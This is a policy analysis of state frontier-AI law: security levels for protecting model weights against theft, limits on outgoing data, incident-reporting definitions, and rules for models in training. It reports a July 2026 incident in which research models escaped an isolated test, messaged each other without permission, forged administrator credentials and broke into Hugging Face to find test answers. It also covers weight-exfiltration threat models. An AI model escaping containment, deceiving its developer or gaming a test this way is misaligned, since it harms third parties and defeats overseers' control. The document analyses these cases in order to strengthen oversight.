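| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; encryption; guarded data centers; outside security reviews |
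| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | More than one person must approve sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; attacks by an elite test team; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption during use; four independent layers |
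| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The biggest change from SL2 to SL3 is that the developer has to assume the attacker is already inside. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all. Some developers may not have reached even SL2, since Thiergart said in an undated talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops.

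At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on software or ordinary hardware at the most critical points. One answer is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

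RAND says its security levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A statute should therefore specify the kind of attacker to defend against and leave the list of measures to an agency, which can revise it.

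The scheme also covers only theft and copying, so a state that adopted it would still need to address modification, which SB 53 includes in its phrase "modification or transfer." One remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and have every server check it before loading the model. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.

### A limit that inspectors can measure

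Model weights are unusually large for a theft target. A model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An attacker could send that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, but a hardware limit of 1 megabyte per second would stretch the transfer to 23 days and give the developer time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to increase the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 to SL4.

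RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right, because the effect depends largely on how heavily people use the model. A public service that generates 1 million tokens a second sends out roughly 4 megabytes of text a second, so the limit has to be at least that high. An attacker who could hide the weights in all of that traffic would need less than six days to steal them. A model that only employees use might generate 10,000 tokens a second. With the limit lowered to match, the same theft would take about 19 months.

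Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut both times by three quarters. A limit is therefore much more useful before release than after it. After release, the developer also needs to check whether the model produced the outgoing text.

### Pairing a security level with a capability threshold

A standard can require a given level of protection for a model's weights once the model reaches a given capability threshold. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry apply security at roughly SL4 to any model that crosses the company's threshold for new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic reasons that a well-funded team that couldn't get help with such weapons through the public product might be able to steal the model.

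The hard part is timing. Testers may discover the ability only after training, when a thief could already have copied the weights, and SL4 may require changes to how data centers are set up. The security therefore has to be in place at a lower alert score. A statute could put it this way, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Before a model reaches the alert score for new biological weapons, a large frontier developer must protect the model's weights against standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Before then, an independent team must spend 60 days trying to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. The developer fails if the team removes more than 1 percent of the file. A developer that has not passed must pause training before the model reaches the alert score.

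The team starts with a researcher's access because a capable attacker will probably get it. Without the last sentence, a developer could miss the deadline and continue training while it worked on the problem.

Failing this test would prove that the security was too weak, but passing would be weaker evidence that it was adequate. Ten testers working for 60 days put in 600 person-days, whereas Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority state operation to 1,000 people working for years, which over two years would be about 500,000 person-days. SL4 assumes a less determined attacker, but still one with access to many software flaws that nobody else knows about. The agency should therefore require both the test and a list of security measures, and ask federal security agencies to help with the testing.

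### What developers have committed to

Anthropic doesn't commit to the SL4 pairing. If a model crosses the new-weapons threshold, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard to a wider set of dangerous uses. GovAI explains that Anthropic has moved security at RAND's higher levels into the recommendations it won't commit to following alone. A leading developer has said what level of security it thinks the danger calls for without promising to provide it, which is a strong argument for a legal requirement.

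RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3, despite the matching number, excludes many of them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. In the same month, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusions from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore does not cover a skilled employee who steals weights for money.

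Anthropic has also started research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It describes the goals in its public roadmap as ambitious but not as "hard commitments." Its SB 53 framework, the document California can enforce, also covers weight protection.

Among other developers, some commit to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

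### Standards a state could adopt by reference

Rather than write its own security standard, a legislature can adopt an existing one by reference, which means naming the document in the statute and making it binding. The statute should name a particular edition so that the outside body that publishes the standard can't change the law by revising it. It should also let an agency adopt later editions after public comment.

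Several suitable standards already exist. RAND's measures for SL3 include the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors holding sensitive government information. For SL4 they include FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for unclassified cloud services. These standards have been in use for years, but they weren't designed for model weights, a huge file that thousands of chips need at once. A state would need to add rules specific to weights, such as limits on outgoing data and a ban on copies outside approved servers.

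The newest federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), deals with threats from the models themselves. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI.) NIST, NSA and CISA published its ten voluntary practices three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The guidance advises developers to restrict channels through which an AI agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored, limit the agent's network access to an approved list, and expect it to find and exploit security flaws frequently. These practices complement the SL5 draft, which has no measures specific to misaligned models. But some of them apply only "where possible," and a state would have to replace that phrase with a firm duty or a list of exceptions.

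The SL5 draft isn't ready for adoption. It is at version 0.1 and leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, which would make it easy to adopt later. A state could still use it now to require early planning, because it concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chipmakers to add security features.

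No federal standard for weight security appears to be close. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works on voluntary guidelines and agreements. In May, NIST planned to start releasing a series of draft AI cybersecurity guidelines in the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists possible new resources for model developers only as future work, and those would concern incidents.

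### Slower research and smaller developers

Tight security slows researchers down. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can reduce the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Security hampers research much more at SL5, where the draft requires each store of weights to stay in a single facility and large transfers to travel on encrypted physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

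Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent theft, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, but an attack with the stolen model would mostly hurt other people. That justifies a law requiring more security than companies would choose for themselves, though not SL5 for every model. A state could require SL3 for all frontier models and reserve SL4 for those near the most dangerous thresholds.

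SB 53 applies its duty to secure model weights only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a model can be worth stealing whatever its developer earns, so the required security level should depend on what the model can do. The lower levels rely mostly on commercial products, which RAND recommends over systems built in-house. A small company that needed SL4 could rent computing from a provider that met it, and could copy METR's example framework, which is in the public domain.

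### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can study it closely, and businesses can run it on their own computers without sending data to the developer. Once the weights are public, there is no point in guarding the developer's copy, and RAND excludes such models from its scheme.

Any rule that ties security to capability has a loophole unless it also restricts publication. If a law only required SL4 for a dangerous model, the developer could avoid the expense of keeping out foreign intelligence agencies by giving the weights to everyone, including those agencies. A model that is too dangerous to leave poorly guarded is also too dangerous to publish, so the same threshold should trigger both the security duty and a restriction on release. Below that threshold, developers should remain free to publish.

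Foreign open-weight models limit what such a restriction can achieve. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and a US state can't stop it from releasing the next one. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, guarding an older one at SL4 does little good. The agency could then lower the requirement, using the federal center's published assessments of Chinese models as evidence. It should compare dangerous abilities directly rather than general benchmark scores, since a model that is good at coding may be much weaker in biology.

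### How much to publish

A detailed public account of a company's security could help attackers, so SB 53 lets a developer redact sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full text. But a developer could also use redactions to hide weak security, because it makes the first judgment about which ones are "necessary" and the redaction rule doesn't require it to send the state an unredacted copy.

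Companies can safely publish more about their security than they might admit. In 2024, Anthropic listed many of its planned controls, including fake model weights placed as bait for intruders. It has since redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Disclosure rules can distinguish between what a system should withstand and exactly how it works. A law could require every developer to publish the kind of attacker it prepares for, the models covered, and the date and result of its last outside test. Software versions, storage locations, alarm settings and unrepaired flaws should stay secret. A developer that fails a test could have 90 days to make repairs before publishing the result.

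Someone outside the company also needs to see the redacted parts. Anthropic promises an outside review of the redactions in its risk reports when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information important for judging the risk. The reviewer can publicly disagree with the redactions without revealing what they hide. A state could require such reviews for security descriptions. It should be careful about collecting the full documents, because a server holding every developer's security plans would be worth attacking. Officials could instead read the most sensitive pages at the developer's offices and take away only their findings.

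## Specifying which incidents must be reported, and how fast

When safeguards or security fail, officials can't warn other companies or help contain the damage unless someone tells them. California, New York and Illinois therefore require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline but copied its definition of an incident. The definition matters more, because the deadline applies only to events that the definition covers.

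### Four kinds of incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same list.

| Kind of incident | Death or injury required? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Not always: more than $1 billion in property damage is enough, as are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
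| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

These conditions produce some odd results. A developer must report an incident in which a runaway model breaks one person's wrist, but not one in which it causes $900 million in damage and injures no one, unless the deception clause applies. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft.

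SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" that also counts thefts of model weights that lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the company must report. If thieves used a stolen model to take $10 million from a bank, the theft of the model would be a critical safety incident only under the whistleblower chapter.

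### Who must report, and when

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
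| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Same on the state's form, though the duty itself lists only the first three |

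California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but they can fine only large ones for failing to do so. All three states can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

California and New York differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run as well as on its length. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, while New York requires one once there is a "reasonable belief" that it has. The article describes New York's trigger as a significant win for the state's legislators. Without such a trigger, a developer can put off the deadline by continuing to investigate.

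The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from a reasonable belief. The sensible reading is that the earlier deadline applies, but a developer could argue that it may choose either. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by keeping only the reasonable belief.

Suppose a model escapes from a test in March 2027 and reaches the computers of a New York hospital.

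| Date | Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, 9 a.m. | Monitoring shows that the model is in the hospital's network | Nothing yet, because nobody is known to be hurt |
| Tuesday, March 2, 2 p.m. | The hospital says that equipment failed and a patient was injured; the model is still active | Warn the police or a health authority by 2 p.m. on March 3; report to New York and Illinois by 2 p.m. on March 5 |
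| Wednesday, March 10 | Investigators confirm that the model caused the injury | Report to California by March 25, or by March 17 if it "discovered" the incident on March 2 |

The 24-hour rule is less strict than it looks because, in all three states, it applies when a developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk. A company could argue that it didn't discover the risk until March 10 and so had until March 11 to call the police, six days after its New York and Illinois reports were due. A drafter should make both deadlines run from when the developer has a reasonable belief.

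The bigger problem is that nothing is due on March 1, when a warning could have protected the patient.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident."

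According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when copies of a research model that the company never meant to release began leaving each other messages without permission. One copy had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related system outage in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance, and testing resumed.

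The copies, which were supposed to work separately, then started to cooperate. Over several days they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems, and obtained some private data. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and put some of Hugging Face's private test data in a public dataset. Most of the copies already had the correct answers but continued because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found them.

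Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, eight days after the company's models got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI linked the alarm to the break-in the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. A week later it added that its models had also used accounts on four other services.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By December, companies had disclosed dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

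On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states, none of them California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Stopping the tests would have prevented a repeat, but also kept OpenAI from measuring the ability that made the models dangerous.

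The 15 attorneys general pointed to possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws because their states had no frontier AI law to cite. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened the investigation described earlier and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta also had an agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Officials therefore had legal tools to use after the incident, but no rule that clearly required OpenAI to tell them about it.

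### Testing the incident against the definition

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Next Web, citing Politico, also reports that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure rules. But Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable.

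Three of the four kinds are easy to rule out:

- The weights clause doesn't apply, whatever the models did inside OpenAI's systems, because there are no reports of death or bodily injury.
- The catastrophic risk clause fits the type of event, since the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion.
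- OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but the third clause also requires death or bodily injury.

The deception clause needs a closer reading because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The models plainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used "deceptive techniques" to do it. Controls can be subverted without deception, and OpenAI's analysis of the causes doesn't list deception among the four patterns of misbehavior it names: cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and adopting goals from one another. But some copies forged credentials to pass as administrators of OpenAI's systems. Presenting false credentials is an ordinary form of deception, even when a computer checks them, and the clause doesn't require the model to deceive a person.

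The clause also excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," but that exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The behavior in question is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI could argue that it had asked the models to hack and had turned off safeguards for that purpose, but the test asked them to attack practice software, not OpenAI. Some of the early rule-breaking also happened in training, outside any evaluation.

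The remaining condition is that the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." The models were trying to cheat on a test, which is far from catastrophic, but the same skills could do much more damage in pursuit of another goal. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" showing that capable AI agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The company would struggle to argue that such an event demonstrated no material increase in risk. However, the clause doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, so a developer could dispute that too.

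There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, and most of the doubt comes from the word "deceptive." A model that breaks out openly is at least as worrying as one that uses deception to escape, so a drafter should drop the word or add a separate clause for escapes.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. Both states copied the whole definition, including the deception clause, so the same doubt will exist there from January.

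### Wider definitions and too many reports

The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident much more easily. Developers would have had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake.

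AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury. That change alone wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt. But according to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

When OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, it proposed covering conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" confidential information. This would cover the break-in, but not an attack that destroyed a company's data without exposing it. It would also exclude near misses, such as a model that reaches the internet without permission but hasn't yet entered anyone else's systems.

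The July incident shows why near misses should be reported. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorized internet access within 72 hours of May 26, the state would have known by May 29, six weeks before the models began their attack on Hugging Face. Officials might still not have acted in time. But preparing the report would have required somebody at OpenAI to work out what had happened, which its leaders had not done when testing resumed in July.

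A wider definition would produce more reports, many of them trivial. If a developer ran 10 million test tasks a month and its models tried to get around a restriction in 1 of every 10,000, reporting every attempt would produce 1,000 reports a month. At two hours per report, reading them would take about a dozen full-time officials for this company alone. All three states must review every incident report that a developer submits, so trivial reports could delay the review of important ones. Developers would struggle too. The attorneys general's letter quotes a press report that OpenAI's employees sometimes had trouble keeping up with the data from its tests.

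If only 1 in 500 of those attempts got outside the test environment, though, a rule limited to successful escapes would produce two reports a month. A state could similarly sort events by severity, using the categories in OpenAI's review of its models' behavior: the compromise of a whole platform, as at Hugging Face; access to individual accounts; and the use of public websites without breaking into anything. It could require prompt reports of the first two and a periodic count of the third.

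In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the wider duties OpenAI wants would burden smaller companies and protect established ones. This is a stronger argument against expensive monitoring than against reporting, because the report has only four items and a company training a frontier model can probably fill it in. But a company that monitors its models poorly will find few incidents to report, so a reporting duty depends on rules that require companies to monitor models before release.

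### A definition that would have caught it

A state could keep the four existing kinds of incident and add the following, with deadlines chosen only for illustration:

> "Critical safety incident" also means any of the following, whether or not anyone is harmed: (a) a frontier model enters or alters another person's computer system or account without the owner's permission, and no user or employee directed it to do so; (b) a frontier model escapes from an environment that its developer intended to isolate, or reaches the internet from one; or (c) any person or model copies or alters unpublished model weights without authorization. A frontier developer must report the incident within 72 hours after any employee or contractor responsible for safety, security or testing learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. The developer must notify the owner of any affected system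 immediately, and send the state a full account within 45 days. The developer may cover related events in one report, and must send a quarterly count of blocked attempts.

Part (b) would have applied in late May, and part (a) in July. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 23 at the latest. Part (c) covers the theft by a foreign intelligence agency that the current definition leaves out.

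The condition about users in part (a) excludes ordinary crime. Without it, a developer would have to file a report within 72 hours each time it learned that a customer had used its model to break into an account. Those cases matter too, but the state could collect totals instead of individual reports. OpenAI couldn't have used the condition to avoid reporting, because it had directed its models to attack practice software, not Hugging Face.

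Part (b) refers to what the developer "intended to isolate" because testers sometimes leave an escape route open on purpose to see whether a model will take it. Part (b) doesn't cover a model that takes such a route. If the model then enters a stranger's computer, part (a) applies even though the test was deliberate.

The draft also specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't recognize them. If the rule referred only to what "the developer" knew, the company could argue that it knew nothing until those leaders did. The draft makes that argument much harder and gives companies a reason to pass warnings to their leaders quickly.

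The full account matters because early reports are often incomplete. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described an escape during one evaluation. Its August 26 account traced the unauthorized activity to training in May. All three state laws say a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, so a developer could legally leave officials with an account like OpenAI's July statement. OpenAI published its full findings 36 days after its first statement, which suggests a 45-day deadline is workable even for a complicated incident.

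Another gap is that none of the three reporting rules requires a developer whose model attacks another organization to notify that organization. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own, but a smaller company might not have. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require notification in some cases.

Even with this wording, part (b) could produce too many reports if models often reach the internet in harmless ways. After a year or so of seeing what developers report, an agency should be able to move minor events into the quarterly count by regulation.

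### Reports received so far

The public doesn't know how many incidents, if any, developers have reported to California. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state's portal for confidential reports from developers and the public, but gives no totals. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. OpenAI might have filed one about Hugging Face as a precaution, and outsiders would have no way to know.

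The first figures should come from an anonymized summary that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce each year beginning January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois's is due in January 2029.

California's summary may not reveal much. It has to cover critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could leave out reports that officials decided didn't qualify. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers didn't report serious events, or that those events fell outside the definition. The legislature could make the summaries more useful by requiring them to include the total number of reports received, the number that officials rejected, and which part of the definition each rejected report failed to meet. Those details would show, without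 identifying any company, whether the definition was too narrow.

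## Covering models during training and internal use

Most of the models that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A duty that begins at public release would never have applied to that model. Drafters therefore have to decide which duties should begin earlier, while a developer is training a model or using it only internally.

### Why release is too late

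A model can do damage as soon as it can take actions. During reinforcement learning, it may run code and use software tools on thousands of tasks before anyone has finished testing it. Employees may then give it access that no customer would get, including access to the company's code and the computers that train its next model. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if it weakens a safeguard there.

AI that speeds up AI research makes this gap larger. Suppose a company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company makes a year of ordinary progress in that time. At five times the speed, it makes two and a half years' worth. By the time a release rule applied to the first model, the company could have far more capable ones. It might also keep its best model private, if using it for research was worth more than selling access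 to it.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills described below, told followers this could begin in 2027, though with "great uncertainty." Lifland and colleagues give median dates in 2027 for AI that outperforms human AI researchers. These forecasts come from people who support the bills, and they could easily be wrong. But the gap exists either way, because a model can speed up research without designing its successor alone.

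### What SB 53 requires before release

The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025) already covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, but the law's duties before release are much more limited.

California requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. One is the review before the developer decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally." The other is the management of risks from internal use.

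The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, according to the legislative digest of *SB 53*, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

These duties give developers a lot of discretion. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could argue that ten researchers each running 100 copies of a model aren't using it extensively. A model that enters internal use the day after a summary may not appear in one until three months later. The law doesn't require developers to test a model at any particular point in training, or to wait for test results before employees start using it. It also doesn't require a public report on a model that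 the company never releases.

The office can read the summaries, but the section that requires them gives it no power to reject a summary or stop the use described there. The rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the summaries, so a company whose summary hid a known danger could be breaking the law. If the company described the danger candidly, it might be able to continue the use legally.

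### OpenAI's request to change the law

On August 21, 2026, a month after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model couldn't get around internal controls. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which the company hadn't supported until Newsom signed it.

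OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security across the industry, but it also had a commercial reason to want a common rule. The company said its own new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A developer that takes such steps alone can fall behind competitors that don't. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, asking whether xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily."

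Darren Kimura objects that these duties would protect established companies from newer ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules a year earlier. It wrote to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura accepted that the rules could be necessary even if they favored OpenAI.

The objection is stronger for engineering costs than for computing costs. The computing needed to monitor a training run grows with the run, so a small developer would pay less for it, but the cost of the engineers who build the monitoring is closer to fixed. A state could let small developers buy monitoring from the cloud company that rents them chips, which would be better than exempting a small company with a dangerous model.

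The legislature appears not to have made the change. OpenAI published the request only days before the legislative session ended, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, dated December 7, still describes SB 53 as it stood in 2025. California's Attorney General instead sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its model testing adequately, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Even if the suit succeeds, it will address careless testing only after the damage has occurred.

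### AB 1: assessment before use, and emergency orders

AB 1 and SB 27 are proposals that the legislature could amend or reject. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

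| Stage | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No tests at set points | State could order a developer to suspend training | Cap on the share of computing used for frontier research |
| Internal use | Framework must address it; risk summaries to the state | Risk assessment beforehand; state could suspend use | Waiting period before a new model may do frontier AI research |
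| Release | Transparency report | Risk assessment beforehand; state could suspend release | Developer may serve customers during the waiting period |

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Mowshowitz reports that it would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, which would fill a gap in SB 53's list of dangers. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the largest developers.

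"Before internal use" could still be too late. OpenAI traced the first unauthorized activity behind the July incident to training in May, and a company could argue that training a model is not the same as using it. Requiring a full assessment of every version would go too far the other way, since a single training run can produce hundreds of slightly different ones. A drafter could tie the duty to new access and to growth in training compute, with the numbers chosen only for illustration:

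> A large frontier developer must test a frontier model for the listed dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get around oversight before letting the model run code or use the internet, including during reinforcement learning. It must repeat the tests each time the model's training compute doubles. These duties apply whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

If the first test took place at 10^25 operations, a run of 10^26 would need only three more tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. The last sentence would cover research models like the one in the July incident.

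AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Newsweek reports that these could suspend a model's training, use or release. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the office could also use them to contain a critical safety incident or make a developer disclose information about one. Developers would have to report incidents sooner, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

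Suspending training is the least destructive of the three orders. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restart from a recent one. For the cluster of 30,000 chips described earlier, rented at $1.50 per chip-hour, each idle day would cost about $1.1 million. Ten idle days would cost about a tenth as much as the whole run and would also delay the model. Suspending internal use could be riskier if the company relied on the model to monitor its own systems for intruders, so the law should allow an exception for security work.

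An emergency order is only useful if the developer can carry it out. The November recommendations from the Governor of California would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. The law should require companies to rehearse a shutdown, since an untested plan may fail when a model is outside the company's systems. It should also specify what evidence justifies an order and how soon the order expires unless a court extends it. Without those limits, officials might hesitate to use the power in an emergency, or use it too freely.

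### SB 27: limits on AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how quickly the largest developers can improve their models. Lifland and colleagues say its two main limits would begin on April 1, 2027. A bill passed in the ordinary way would not take effect until 2028, so meeting that date would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

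The first limit would cap the percentage of its computing that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and the AI agents that work on them. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage.

The second is a waiting period, also of unspecified length, that begins when the developer last changes a model's weights. During this time the developer could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models. Customers could therefore start using a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it to help develop the next one.

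Restarting the waiting period whenever a model's weights change could give developers a reason to put off safety fixes. Suppose the period is 90 days, and on day 80 the developer finds that the model helps with a dangerous request. Retraining the model to refuse would change its weights and start another 90-day wait. The bill should exempt small changes that an outside evaluator confirms are only for safety.

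From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of development in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to risk reduction. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. The office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News.

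Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' abilities and on how the companies divide computing among risk reduction, research and customers. According to Lifland and colleagues, the reports would include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Independent verification would not be required until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the research cap, though news coverage describes the reports as independently verified. Until then, the state would have no auditing power of its own. At a minimum, the bill should make developers keep detailed records from the first day so that the first verifier can check the earlier months.

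Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The revenue percentage matters because $1 million a day is about $30 million a month. A company covered by the bill would spend more than $83 million a month on frontier research, and might consider the fine worth paying for a lead over its competitors.

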